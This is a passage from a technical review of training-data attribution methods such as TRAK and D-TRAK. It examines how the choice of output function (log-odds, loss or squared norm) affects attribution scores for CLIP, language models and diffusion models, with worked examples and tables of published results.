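The printed version sums over all j, including j = i, which gives log p₁ instead of the log-odds. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 5 (after CLIP's scaling, before the softmax) and three wrong captions have 2, 2 and 1. The sum over the wrong captions is 0.118, so the log-odds are 2.14. Including j = i raises the sum to 1.118 and gives −0.11, the logarithm of p₁ = 0.89.

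With that sum in both terms, f would be exactly the negative of the loss, which Park and colleagues say does not work well. This is probably a typo, because their text and the line just above the formula both define f through log-odds. But anyone who copies the formula into code will get the negative loss. The error matters little for a pair with a low p, but at p = 0.99 it would make the gradient a hundred times smaller.

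CLIP also has no fixed list of classes, so p₁ depends on which other pairs are in the batch. In the example above, adding 596 more wrong captions with a similarity of 1 would bring the batch to 600, the size used in the experiment described below. The log-odds would then fall from 2.14 to −2.40, even though the model and the pair are the same. Each pair's training loss depends on the other pairs in the same way, but TRAK's derivation treats the total loss as a sum of separate terms, one per training example, so that deleting an example deletes one term. Deleting a pair from CLIP's training set also removes it as a wrong answer for other pairs, which the formula doesn't account for.

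### One output per token

For text, Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, by blanking out a name in each passage and training the model to fill it in, as in "__ is the capital of France". Each missing token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes. The output function is again a sum,

f = Σ_k log(p_k/(1 − p_k)),

where p_k is the probability of the correct token at position k, given the rest of the passage. The training loss is the average of −log p_k over the missing tokens.

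Left-to-right language models predict each token from the ones before it, so a passage of T tokens contains T − 1 classification problems. For these models, Khaddaj and colleagues average the outputs over tokens instead of adding them. They credit the averaging to *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024), which uses TRAK to choose pretraining data.

Dividing a query's output by its number of tokens doesn't change the ranking for that query, because it rescales all the scores equally. For training texts, dividing by the number of tokens matters only if the texts vary in length. Engstrom and colleagues cut their training text into slices of 1,024 tokens, so the sum and the average are equivalent. The missing names in the mT5 experiment vary in length, and summing tends to give longer names larger gradients.

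Khaddaj and colleagues print the formula without a logarithm, so it averages the odds, p/(1 − p). This too looks like a slip, since they later use the identity L = log(1 + e^(−f)), which holds only when f is the log-odds. Taken literally, the formula would reverse the weighting that the loss produces. The gradient of the odds is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by the odds, so a token at p = 0.99 would count 99 times as much as one at p = 0.5.

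### Why the sum does not determine the loss

Each prediction still has the loss log(1 + e^(−f_k)), as in a classifier. The total loss is the sum of these terms, and it depends on how the log-odds are spread over the predictions, not only on their sum. Two predictions that both have log-odds of 0 have a total loss of 1.39. Two with log-odds of 4 and −4 have the same sum, but their total loss is 4.04, nearly all of it from the second prediction.

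So the loss is not a function of f at all, let alone the convex one that TRAK's derivation requires, and the training-side weight ∂L/∂f has no definite value. Up to a constant factor if the loss is an average, the loss gradient for a training text is

∇L = −Σ_k (1 − p_k)∇f_k,

whereas a summed output with one weight q gives −q Σ_k ∇f_k. In general, the two agree only if all the p_k are equal.

For CLIP, the approximation may be quite good, because p₁ and p₂ both depend on the similarity S_ii and should rise and fall together. If their log-odds are 3 and 2, for example, the true loss is 0.176, and replacing both log-odds with their average of 2.5 gives 0.158. In language models, the probabilities vary much more from token to token. Some tokens are almost certain from the context, such as the second half of a familiar name, while others are hard to predict.

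It is possible to keep the logistic regression exact, apart from linearisation, by treating every token as a training example of its own. Deleting a text then means deleting a group of tokens. With the same simplifications that TRAK makes for classifiers, the score of text i becomes

φ(z)ᵀ (Σ_j Σ_k φ_jk φ_jkᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_k (1 − p_ik)φ_ik,

where φ_jk is the projected log-odds gradient of token k in text j. This differs from the summed version in two places. The weights 1 − p now apply to tokens, and the Gram matrix adds up outer products token by token. If the gradients are summed first, the Gram matrix also contains products between different tokens of the same text. When ten tokens have the same gradient φ, the summed version contributes 100φφᵀ and the token version only 10φφᵀ, so repetitive texts have a disproportionate effect on the matrix. The disadvantage of the token version is that it needs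 a separate gradient for every token.

The other argument for log-odds is that, unlike the loss, they change almost linearly as examples enter or leave the training set. This argument still applies when outputs are added, because if the log-odds of each token are linear in the training data, so is their sum. However, the evidence for this linearity comes from image classifiers, and it may not hold for tokens.

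### Three tokens, two rankings

For a classifier, a query's loss gradient and log-odds gradient are parallel. When a query has several tokens, they usually aren't, because the loss gradient weights each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, while the log-odds gradient weights all tokens equally.

Suppose that the query is a question whose answer is "Addis Ababa", and that the model splits the answer into three tokens.

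| Token | p | Log-odds | Loss | Weight in the log-odds gradient | Weight in the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.20 | −1.39 | 1.609 | 1 | 0.80 |
| is | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ababa | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.10 |

Choosing the city is the hard part, and once the first token is in place, the other two are nearly determined. If the three tokens' gradients are equal in length and mutually orthogonal, the angle between the two summed gradients is 49 degrees.

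Suppose training text A is about the person in the question and raises the log-odds of "Add" by 0.3, while training text B only repeats the name of the city, which raises the log-odds of "is" and "Ababa" by 0.4 each. B has the larger effect on the summed log-odds (0.8 against 0.3), but A has the larger effect on the loss, lowering it by 0.24 to first order, against 0.044 for B. Text A raises the probability of the full answer, which is the product of the three token probabilities, from 0.178 to 0.225, and text B raises it only to 0.185.

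The loss seems a better output than summed log-odds for explaining why the model gives a particular answer, because the loss is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability. Summed log-odds keep rising when a nearly certain token becomes more certain, although this hardly changes what the model writes.

The same problem arises on the training side if "Addis Ababa" occurs in a training text. Averaging 1 − p over the three tokens gives the example a single weight of 0.30, which applies equally to each token. The loss gradient has the same total weight, 0.91, but puts 0.80 of it on the first token.

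The choice of measured output now also matters. For a single label, switching from log-odds to loss only reverses the ranking of retrained models. With two tokens, a model with log-odds of 6 and −4 has a higher sum than a model with 0 and 0, but also a higher loss (4.02 against 1.39). The first model is therefore better by summed log-odds but worse by loss, so the LDS for one output may not be similar to the LDS for the other.

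### Removing image-caption pairs and facts

To test their CLIP scores, Park and colleagues trained CLIP on MS COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and computed TRAK scores from 100 models. For each of 100 randomly chosen image-caption pairs from the validation set, they removed the training pairs with the highest scores, retrained from scratch ten times, and measured how much the cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell.

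Removing 400 pairs, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours of the target in CLIP's own vector space lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. These drops are in cosine similarity divided by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarities across the dataset, so 0.36 is about a third of that range.

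The nearest neighbours also looked different from the pairs that TRAK ranked highest. For a picture of giraffes whose caption did not mention them, the neighbours all showed giraffes, while TRAK's top pairs had captions containing "a couple of animals" and images that did not always show giraffes. This would be expected if the scores reflect how the model learned to match this caption, but it is only one example.

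The mT5 experiment tested fact tracing, which means finding the training texts from which a language model learned a fact. It used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark of short encyclopedia passages labeled with the facts they state. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter mT5 on the passages and kept the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, an attribution method had to rank the passages that state it above 300 distractors. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over facts of one divided by the rank of the first correct passage. A method whose first correct passage always ranked second would score 0.5.

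TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and doesn't use the model, scored 0.77. But a passage that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from, so a removal test was run on 50 of the facts. The test pooled the 500 highest-ranked passages for each fact, removed them from a training set of about 1.56 million, and fine-tuned the original mT5 again on the rest.

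| Passages removed | Number removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 17,914 | 34% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 18,146 | 10% |
| All passages labelled as stating the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The accuracies are averages over eight fine-tuned models. The comparison with BM25 is fair because the two removals were almost the same size. Removing every passage labelled as stating the facts had little effect, perhaps because the labels are incomplete or because the model can combine other facts. The model can also learn a pattern of wording, so a passage saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

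Both experiments are good evidence that TRAK finds influential training data outside image classification, but neither isolates the effect of the output function. TracIn uses loss gradients, but it also lacks the Gram matrix, and TRAK did badly on classifiers without that matrix. Nearest-neighbour search and BM25 use no output function. The experiments also measured cosine similarity and accuracy rather than the summed log-odds used to compute the scores, so they show only that the scores apply to related quantities.

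Engstrom and colleagues scored about 217 million slices of web text by their predicted effect on the loss for a target task, such as answering reading-comprehension questions, and trained 125-million-parameter models on the best slices. On all four target tasks, these models outperformed models trained on random data, including a 1.3-billion-parameter model with ten times the compute. If Engstrom and colleagues used averaged log-odds as features, as Khaddaj and colleagues report, then log-odds features were good enough to predict a loss. But each slice's score was an average over many queries, which may smooth out errors in the weighting of single tokens, and Engstrom and colleagues did not report results for loss gradients on the same tasks.

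### A direct comparison

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of the output function itself. It compares several output functions and reports that loss gradients performed best. The experiments use language models of up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 160 billion tokens of web text, and the paper introduces an attribution method called TrackStar. TrackStar takes the loss gradient of each text, rescales it with optimiser statistics, projects it to 65,536 dimensions and applies a Gram-matrix correction. It then scales each vector to unit length, so the score is a cosine similarity.

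In their replication, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank depended heavily on the number of candidates it had to search. It was 0.401 with 300 distractors, close to the original 0.42, but only 0.001 when TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset.

The table shows their results on the full set for the 8-billion-parameter model, over 5,415 facts. The last column gives the results of a test they call tail-patching. They train the finished model for one step on each of the top ten retrieved sentences separately, then average the changes in the probability of the correct answer.

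| Method | Gradient | Gram matrix | Unit length | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Log-odds | Yes | No | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Plain inner product | Loss | No | No | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Cosine similarity | Loss | No | Yes | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Cosine similarity with Gram matrix | Loss | Yes | Yes | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| TrackStar | Loss | Adjusted to the task | Yes | 0.365 | +0.90% |
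| BM25 | None | No | No | 0.592 | +0.41% |

Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's failure largely to its not scaling gradients to unit length and its use of log-odds gradients with a correction for each example instead of each token. The missing scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain inner product of loss gradients also lacks it and does far better. TRAK and the plain inner product also differ in their use of the Gram matrix, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the output function. But adding the Gram matrix to cosine similarity helped slightly, so it is unlikely to have caused TRAK's failure.

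The objection to the correction is the same token-weighting problem, which the per-example weight could not compensate for. In the replication, this weight was one minus the average token probability. It ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 across sentences and had little effect on the results.

That narrow range may also explain why the loss does well here when it appears to do badly for classifiers. Loss gradients make confident examples almost vanish from a classifier's Gram matrix. In a language model with an average 1 − p of at least 0.6 on every sentence, few sentences should vanish. The loss still has the advantage of weighting tokens correctly, which does not apply when there is only a single label. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the opposite case, where very large logits push p to 1 and many training-side weights become zero. They dropped the weights for that reason and found that the scores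 were no worse and often better. So the best output function probably depends on how closely a model has fitted its training data.

The tests may favour the loss somewhat. To first order, a training step on a sentence changes the log-probability of the answer by an inner product between two loss gradients, rescaled by the optimiser, so tail-patching measures almost directly what a loss-gradient method computes. It also does not measure the influence of sentences the model saw early in training, whose effect may no longer show in the final gradients. Mean reciprocal rank does not have this bias, but it favours methods that find sentences stating the fact, and these are not always the influential ones. In the same tail-patching test, sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, less than the sentences TrackStar chose. Retraining would settle the question, but Chang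 and colleagues rule it out at this scale because it would take too much compute.

### Comparing two answers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use different scalars for language models. Khaddaj and colleagues use the average token log-odds in their attribution formula. Sindlinger and colleagues use the loss of a sentence or, for questions of grammar, the difference between two losses.

A difference between two answers has an advantage that is easiest to see when each answer is a single token. Write u_A and u_B for the logits of answers A and B. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels:

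log p_A − log p_B = u_A − u_B.

The difference between the log-probabilities of A and B is linear in the logits and does not level off when the model is confident. It equals the log-odds of A in a choice between A and B alone. If retraining changes the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of B from 0.3 to 0.2, the loss on A rises by 0.41, but the difference stays at 0.69. Attribution based on the loss therefore credits training texts that made some third answer less likely, whereas attribution based on the difference credits only those that favoured A over B. For longer answers, the normalising terms do not fully cancel, because tokens after the point where the answers diverge have different contexts, and the weighting by 1 − p returns.

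## Diffusion models: the squared norm against the training loss

Two candidate output functions for a diffusion model can have gradients that point in quite different directions, whereas in a classifier the query's loss gradient and log-odds gradient lie along the same line. While adapting TRAK to diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues found by accident that the gradient of the training loss is far from the best choice, even for predicting the training loss itself.

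Their main experiments always measure the simple loss and change only the feature function, for both the query and the training images. The first experiments use CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of automobiles and horses, and a network with 35.7 million parameters. To compute the LDS, they drew 64 random halves of the training set and trained three networks on each. They then evaluated the simple loss of every test image at all 1,000 timesteps, with three draws of noise at each. The test images were 1,000 held-out photographs and 1,000 images generated by the model. Unless stated otherwise, the gradients come from a single network trained on all 5,000 images.

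Papers on diffusion models usually give the LDS as a percentage, so 10.66% means a rank correlation of 0.107.

### Seven ways to get one number from a noise prediction

The Jacobian J of the noise prediction ε_θ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, with one row for each of the prediction's 3,072 entries and one column per parameter. By the chain rule, any function of the noise prediction has a gradient of the form vᵀJ, where the vector v holds a weight for each row of J. Choosing a feature function therefore amounts to choosing v. For the simple loss and the squared norm, the gradients are

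∇‖ε − ε_θ‖² = 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀJ

∇‖ε_θ‖² = 2ε_θᵀJ,

averaged over timesteps and draws of noise. The simple loss weights each row by the error in that entry of the prediction, and the squared norm weights it by the entry itself.

Zheng and colleagues tried six alternatives to the simple loss. The table applies all seven functions to an imaginary image with two pixel values, where the added noise is ε = (1.0, −0.5) and the prediction is ε_θ = (0.9, −0.7).

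| Feature function | Definition at one timestep | Value | Row weights v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | ‖ε − ε_θ‖² | 0.05 | (−0.2, −0.4) |
| Variational bound | w_t‖ε − ε_θ‖² | 0.05w_t | (−0.2w_t, −0.4w_t) |
| Squared norm | ‖ε_θ‖² | 1.30 | (1.8, −1.4) |
| 2-norm | Square root of the squared norm | 1.14 | (0.79, −0.61) |
| 1-norm | Sum of the absolute values | 1.6 | (1, −1) |
| Average | Mean of the entries | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
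| Maximum norm | Largest absolute value | 0.9 | (1, 0) |

The variational bound is the objective from which the simple loss derives. It bounds the negative log-likelihood of an image, and it multiplies the squared error at each timestep by

w_t = β_t² / (2σ_t²α_t(1 − ᾱ_t)).

Here β_t is the variance of the noise added at step t, α_t = 1 − β_t, ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to t, and σ_t² is the variance of step t when the model generates an image. The simple loss omits this weight because images look better without it.

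The next table gives the LDS for each feature function, with gradients projected to 4,096 dimensions. The last column is for generated images and the others are for held-out images.

| Feature function | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps | Generated, 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss (TRAK) | 10.66% | 19.50% | 22.42% | 15.46% |
| Variational bound | 8.46% | 9.07% | 13.19% | 5.80% |
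| Squared norm | 24.78% | 30.81% | 32.37% | 23.94% |
| 2-norm | 24.72% | 30.91% | 32.35% | 23.82% |
| 1-norm | 23.44% | 30.36% | 32.29% | 23.78% |
| Average | 24.91% | 29.15% | 30.39% | 21.48% |
| Maximum norm | 5.22% | 11.54% | 22.25% | 15.94% |

Four of the alternatives beat the simple loss by a wide margin, and with only 10 timesteps they beat the simple loss with 1,000 timesteps. The squared norm and the 2-norm are almost tied, as expected. Gaussian noise with 3,072 entries nearly always has a length close to √3072, or about 55, so when the network predicts the noise well, dividing by the length is close to dividing by a constant.

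The average gives the most surprising result of the four. Its row weights are the same for every image and timestep, so v contains no information about the image or the noise, yet the average's LDS is only two points below that of the squared norm.

The other two alternatives show that a mismatch with the measured output does not help by itself. The maximum norm uses one row of J at each timestep and ignores the other 3,071. Its LDS is half that of the simple loss with 10 timesteps and matches it only at 1,000, when it has sampled many different rows.

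The variational bound did worse than the simple loss at every budget, probably because its weights w_t are so uneven. With the noise schedule in these experiments and the common choice σ_t² = β_t, w_t is 0.5 at the first timestep and about 0.01 or less from the hundredth onwards. The first timestep then has about 89% of the total weight in a sample of 10 evenly spaced timesteps, and over a third in a sample of 100.

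### Moving from one gradient to the other

To see how the LDS changes between the simple loss and the squared norm, Zheng and colleagues built features from a mixture,

η‖ε_θ‖² + (1 − η)(‖ε − ε_θ‖² − ‖ε_θ‖²),

whose gradient is 2(ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε)ᵀJ. At η = 1 this is the gradient of the squared norm. At η = 0.5 it is half the gradient of the simple loss, which gives the same ranking as TRAK. At η = 0 it is −2εᵀJ, which weights the rows of J by the added noise and does not use the predicted noise at all.

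The simple loss, at η = 0.5, had the lowest LDS of any point on the line. The LDS rose as η moved away from 0.5 in either direction, and this held with 10, 100 and 1,000 timesteps.

That both ends do well is less of a coincidence than it seems. Write r = ε_θ − ε for the prediction error. The row weights, apart from the factor of 2, are then

(2η − 1)ε + ηr.

In a well-trained network, r is small for most timesteps, so the weights are about ε at one end and exactly −ε at the other. The sign cancels in the score because it appears in both the query's features and the training features. The two ends are therefore nearly the same method, so their agreement counts as a single finding.

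The noise term vanishes only at η = 0.5, leaving just the error term. If r is a fifth as long as ε, then at η = 0.6 the noise term is 0.2 times the length of ε and the error term is 0.12 times, so the noise term is already larger. The experiment thus compares features weighted by the prediction error with features weighted by the noise, and the error-weighted features do worse. Zheng and colleagues infer that the norm-based functions retain more of the information in J, but they do not claim a theoretical explanation.

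### Measuring something other than the simple loss

One appendix experiment, on held-out CIFAR-2 images with 100 timesteps, does change the measured output. In the table below, each row is a feature function and each column is the output measured on the retrained models.

| Feature function | Simple loss measured | Variational bound measured | Squared norm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss | 19.50% | 20.54% | 0.16% |
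| Variational bound | 9.07% | 15.65% | 0.13% |
| Squared norm | 30.81% | 27.06% | 0.57% |
| 1-norm | 30.36% | 27.40% | 0.55% |

When the measured output is the variational bound, the bound's own gradient is again the worst of the four. The finding therefore holds for both losses, but they are closely related, so the second column is not a very different test.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that no feature function predicts the squared norm of retrained models, not even the squared norm itself. The same happened when the measured output was the 1-norm or the maximum norm. D-TRAK therefore attributes the loss, and its scores should not be read as effects on the size of the noise prediction.

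Zheng and colleagues suggest that the norms may not be close to linear in the training examples, which Park and colleagues give as the condition for a high LDS. Alternatively, the choice of training subset may barely change the norm, since every reasonable network predicts noise of about the right length. Random differences between training runs would then determine the ranking of subsets, and no attribution method could predict it. Training many more networks per subset would help distinguish between these explanations.

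### Faces, paintings and the full CIFAR-10

For the larger comparison, they fixed the squared norm as D-TRAK's feature function and raised the projection dimension to 32,768. They took 5,000 images at 64 by 64 pixels from CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. For ArtBench, a collection of paintings sorted by style, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, instead of training a network from scratch. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones (25.5 million in this case). ArtBench-2 has 5,000 training images in two styles, post-impressionism and ukiyo-e, and ArtBench-5 has 12,500 in five.

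In each cell, the first number is the LDS on held-out images and the second is the LDS on generated images.

| Dataset | TRAK, 10 timesteps | D-TRAK, 10 timesteps | TRAK, 100 timesteps | D-TRAK, 100 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 11.42 / 5.78% | 26.79 / 18.82% | 23.59 / 15.87% | 33.74 / 25.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 / 2.20% | 14.69 / 11.05% | 13.62 / 10.33% | 20.56 / 16.11% |
| CelebA | 11.28 / 7.02% | 22.83 / 16.84% | 20.02 / 14.71% | 28.69 / 21.47% |
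| ArtBench-2 | 12.26 / 7.78% | 27.61 / 24.16% | 27.28 / 20.02% | 32.38 / 26.53% |
| ArtBench-5 | 9.79 / 8.79% | 22.84 / 21.56% | 21.03 / 19.54% | 27.46 / 23.85% |

D-TRAK has the higher LDS in every comparison. Even with 10 timesteps, it scores higher than TRAK with 100, although the difference on held-out ArtBench-2 images is only a third of a point, within the error. Computing a gradient takes the same amount of compute for both functions, so using 10 timesteps instead of 100 reduces compute roughly tenfold.

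However, the gap narrows as the number of timesteps grows. On held-out ArtBench-2 images it falls from 15 points to 5, and on CIFAR-10 from 12 to 7. So much of D-TRAK's advantage is that it needs fewer gradients. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) similarly argues that gradients of the training loss are noisy and need a lot of averaging. But this can't fully explain D-TRAK's advantage on CIFAR-2, where a gap of 10 points remained with all 1,000 timesteps.

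The Gram matrix still matters at least as much as the feature function. On held-out CIFAR-2 images, plain inner products of simple-loss gradients reached about 5% with either 10 or 100 timesteps, less than the 8.54% from cosine similarity between CLIP's image vectors, which does not use the diffusion model. Journey TRAK, which attributes the partly denoised images produced during generation, scored below TRAK on every dataset with 100 timesteps when averaged over the whole generation process. With 10 timesteps, it scored above TRAK on CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10.

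### Removing 1,000 images

The LDS results all use the simple loss as the measured output, whereas the removal test compares generated images. For each of 60 generated images per dataset, across three datasets, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-scoring training images. They then measured the pixel distance and the cosine similarity of CLIP vectors between the images generated before and after the removal. A larger distance and a lower similarity both mean that the removed images mattered more.

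| Dataset | Median distance, TRAK | Median distance, D-TRAK | Median CLIP similarity, TRAK | Median CLIP similarity, D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.90 | 8.97 | 0.943 | 0.881 |
| CelebA | 11.02 | 15.07 | 0.942 | 0.896 |
| ArtBench-2 | 168.37 | 187.61 | 0.840 | 0.769 |

(For ArtBench-2, the distance is between compressed encodings of the images instead of pixels, so its scale is different.)

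D-TRAK's removals changed the pictures more than TRAK's did on every dataset. The median distance was 52% larger on CIFAR-2, 37% larger on CelebA and 11% larger on ArtBench-2. In one CIFAR-2 example, a picture of an automobile still showed an automobile after random removal and after TRAK's removal. After D-TRAK's removal, it looked like a mixture of an automobile and a horse.

This is useful evidence because neither the distance nor the CLIP similarity is a function of the simple loss. If the squared norm did well only because of a quirk of the LDS benchmark, we would not expect it to find images whose removal changes the generated image. However, the 1,000 images removed are a fifth of the training set on these datasets, so the test gives little evidence about whether a method can pick out the few most important examples.

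### Checkpoints, timesteps and damping

Several choices in the experiments could favour one feature function over the other, and the appendix to the D-TRAK paper examines them one at a time.

The choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of the network from which the gradients come, matters most. D-TRAK did best with the final checkpoint, while TRAK did better with an earlier one. The tables above use only final checkpoints, so they understate TRAK's best performance. On ArtBench-2, TRAK with its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps came close to D-TRAK.

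Zheng and colleagues defend their default on practical grounds. Finding the best checkpoint requires computing attributions many times, a user may have only the final model, and computing a thousand gradients per image takes too long. These are good reasons to prefer D-TRAK in practice, but they don't settle whether the squared norm is a better function when these limits don't apply. It may be better for the small networks trained from scratch but not for the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model.

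Ensembles give the same impression. With eight models and 100 timesteps, TRAK reached 33.91% on held-out ArtBench-2 images and D-TRAK 34.24%, a difference smaller than the error on either number. On CIFAR-2 the same comparison gave 28.59% and 35.42%. (Datamodels, which need no gradients, reached only 16.94% on CIFAR-2 with 512 retrained networks.)

Each model in these ensembles trains on half the data. With 100 timesteps, using one such model instead of a network trained on all the data raised TRAK's score on held-out CIFAR-2 images from 23.59% to 25.52% and lowered D-TRAK's from 33.74% to 32.26%. ArtBench-2 shows the same pattern with smaller differences. Earlier checkpoints and networks trained on half the data both fit the full training set less closely, and the simple loss does better with both. The same effect may explain why loss gradients seem to work better in language models than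 in classifiers that fit nearly every training image.

The choice of timesteps gives D-TRAK less of an advantage than one might expect. The next table compares three ways of using 100 gradients per image, scored on held-out CIFAR-2 images.

| Timesteps | Draws of noise at each | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, evenly spaced | 10 | 16.57% | 30.71% |
| 100, evenly spaced | 1 | 24.00% | 34.24% |
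| The first 100 | 1 | 17.68% | 34.90% |

Computing gradients at more timesteps helps both methods more than drawing more noise samples at the same timesteps. TRAK also needs timesteps from the whole range, whereas D-TRAK does just as well with only the first 100, where the images contain little noise. Zheng and colleagues used evenly spaced timesteps throughout, which is the better choice for TRAK.

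The last choice is damping. The diffusion experiments invert ΦᵀΦ + λI instead of ΦᵀΦ, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. Some damping is necessary because a Gram matrix built from 5,000 training images has a rank of at most 5,000, so it has no inverse in 32,768 dimensions. With damping, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue g is divided by g + λ instead of g. If λ is much larger than every g, the reweighting disappears and the score reduces to plain gradient similarity.

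The value of λ had a large effect on the LDS. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 5 million, separately for TRAK and D-TRAK, and reported the highest LDS for each. These scores are all somewhat inflated because λ was chosen on the same benchmark. For users who cannot choose λ this way because they don't have hundreds of retrained models, Zheng and colleagues suggest looking at the top-ranked images for several values of λ or building a smaller benchmark.

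Tuning λ separately was still the right decision, because damping makes the score depend on the scale of the feature function. Suppose the simple loss has gradients a tenth as long as those of the squared norm. Its Gram matrix is then a hundred times smaller, so where the squared norm has g = 100, the simple loss has g = 1. With λ = 10, damping raises the divisor from 100 to 110 for the squared norm, but from 1 to 11 for the simple loss. The same λ therefore damps the simple loss much more heavily, and a comparison of feature functions at a fixed λ is partly a comparison of amounts of damping.

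### Later comparisons

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report scores for both TRAK and D-TRAK, but many of these scores are not new evidence. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) lists the same ArtBench numbers for both methods as the original D-TRAK paper, to the second decimal. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) does the same for CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, but includes only the results for 10 timesteps, where TRAK looks worst. Four of D-TRAK's five authors also worked on that paper.

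Zhao and colleagues ran a new removal test, in which D-TRAK did less well than before. Its median pixel distance was 7.68 on CIFAR-2 and 13.18 on CelebA, compared with 8.97 and 15.07 in 2023. They did not repeat the test for TRAK, so the size of the gap between D-TRAK and TRAK is unknown. Their own method compares small patches of the generated image with patches of the training images and uses no gradients, so it has no output function. It did better than D-TRAK on the removal test, with distances of 8.43 and 14.38, but had a lower LDS on generated images (15.91% against 18.82% on CIFAR-2), so the two tests can rank methods differently.

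Li, Le and colleagues (2025) independently compared the two methods in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*. They trained their own models and measured the LDS of both methods on generated images from four datasets. Two of the datasets are new. Naruto has 1,221 images from the animated series, and SB-Pokemon has 600 synthetic pictures, 20 for each of 10 Pokémon characters, 10 artistic styles and 10 backgrounds. As in the original study, they used the simple loss as the measured output and took the gradients from the final checkpoint.

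They mainly study a different modification, which splits the network's parameters into groups, such as layers, and learns a weight for each group's contribution to the score. The last two columns show the results with these weights.

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | TRAK with learned weights | D-TRAK with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtBench-2 | 18.39% | 22.72% | 22.15% | 25.15% |
| Naruto | 14.61% | 16.75% | 17.02% | 17.85% |
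| SB-Pokemon | 10.68% | 33.88% | 12.24% | 35.05% |
| CIFAR-2 | 8.51% | 10.17% | 10.59% | 12.18% |

The gap has the same direction on all four datasets, but its size varies. Without learned weights, it ranges from less than 2 points on CIFAR-2 to 23 on SB-Pokemon. On generated CIFAR-2 images, Zheng and colleagues had found a gap of 13 points with 10 timesteps and 10 points with 100.

It is not clear why the CIFAR-2 result shrank so much. Li and colleagues evaluated the simple loss with 50 noise samples per image, while the original study used 3,000. Using fewer samples makes the measured output noisier, which lowers the LDS, but it should lower both methods' scores by about the same factor. Instead, the ratio of D-TRAK's score to TRAK's fell from 1.6 (with 100 timesteps) to 1.2. Li and colleagues also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training,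 while Zheng and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1. If anything, a network without dropout should fit its training images more closely, which should make the simple loss a worse output function and widen the gap.

Damping is another possible explanation. In Li and colleagues' experiments on ArtBench-2, plain gradient similarity reached 17.63%, so TRAK's Gram matrix added less than a percentage point. In the original study, a similar baseline reached 13.85% and TRAK reached 20.02%. Heavier damping would shrink the gain, since it makes TRAK behave more like plain gradient similarity, but other differences between the set-ups could too.

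The SB-Pokemon result is just as hard to explain. A model fine-tuned on only 600 images could nearly memorise them, which would make the prediction errors in the simple loss very small. But the gap is only 2 points on Naruto, which is also a small dataset with the same fine-tuning procedure.

On the other three datasets, learning the group weights raised TRAK's score by about as much as switching to the squared norm did. TRAK with learned weights scored slightly higher than unweighted D-TRAK on Naruto and CIFAR-2, and half a point lower on ArtBench-2. D-TRAK also improved with learned weights, so the gains from the two changes are partly additive.

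TRAK and D-TRAK differ only in the feature function when the rest of the set-up is the same. Comparisons with newer methods are harder to interpret. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists five design choices that separate its method from D-TRAK and other predecessors, including which function it differentiates, whether the query and the training images receive the same noise, and whether the gradients are normalised. A higher LDS for such a method does not by itself mean that its output function is better.

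## Attribution at different denoising steps

Almost all diffusion results so far are for a loss that combines all noise levels. L_t(x; θ) is the squared error of the noise prediction at timestep t, averaged over draws of noise. The simple loss is the average of L_t over all timesteps.

Timesteps raise three separate questions in attribution. The first is which training images shaped the finished picture. The measured output is then a property of that picture, such as its simple loss. The second is which training images shaped a single denoising step, such as the one at t = 400 that turns a grey blur into something like a bird. The measured output then has to depend on t and on the partly denoised image at that step. The third is which timesteps to average over, since computing 1,000 gradients per image takes a lot of compute. Ideally this choice affects only the accuracy of the scores, but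 it can also change what they measure.

### An output function for one step

If one stops generation at the noisy image x_t and completes it many times with fresh randomness, one gets a distribution of possible final images. At t = T this distribution covers everything the model can generate, and at t = 0 it contains only the finished image. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues introduced Journey TRAK, which attributes this distribution to training examples.

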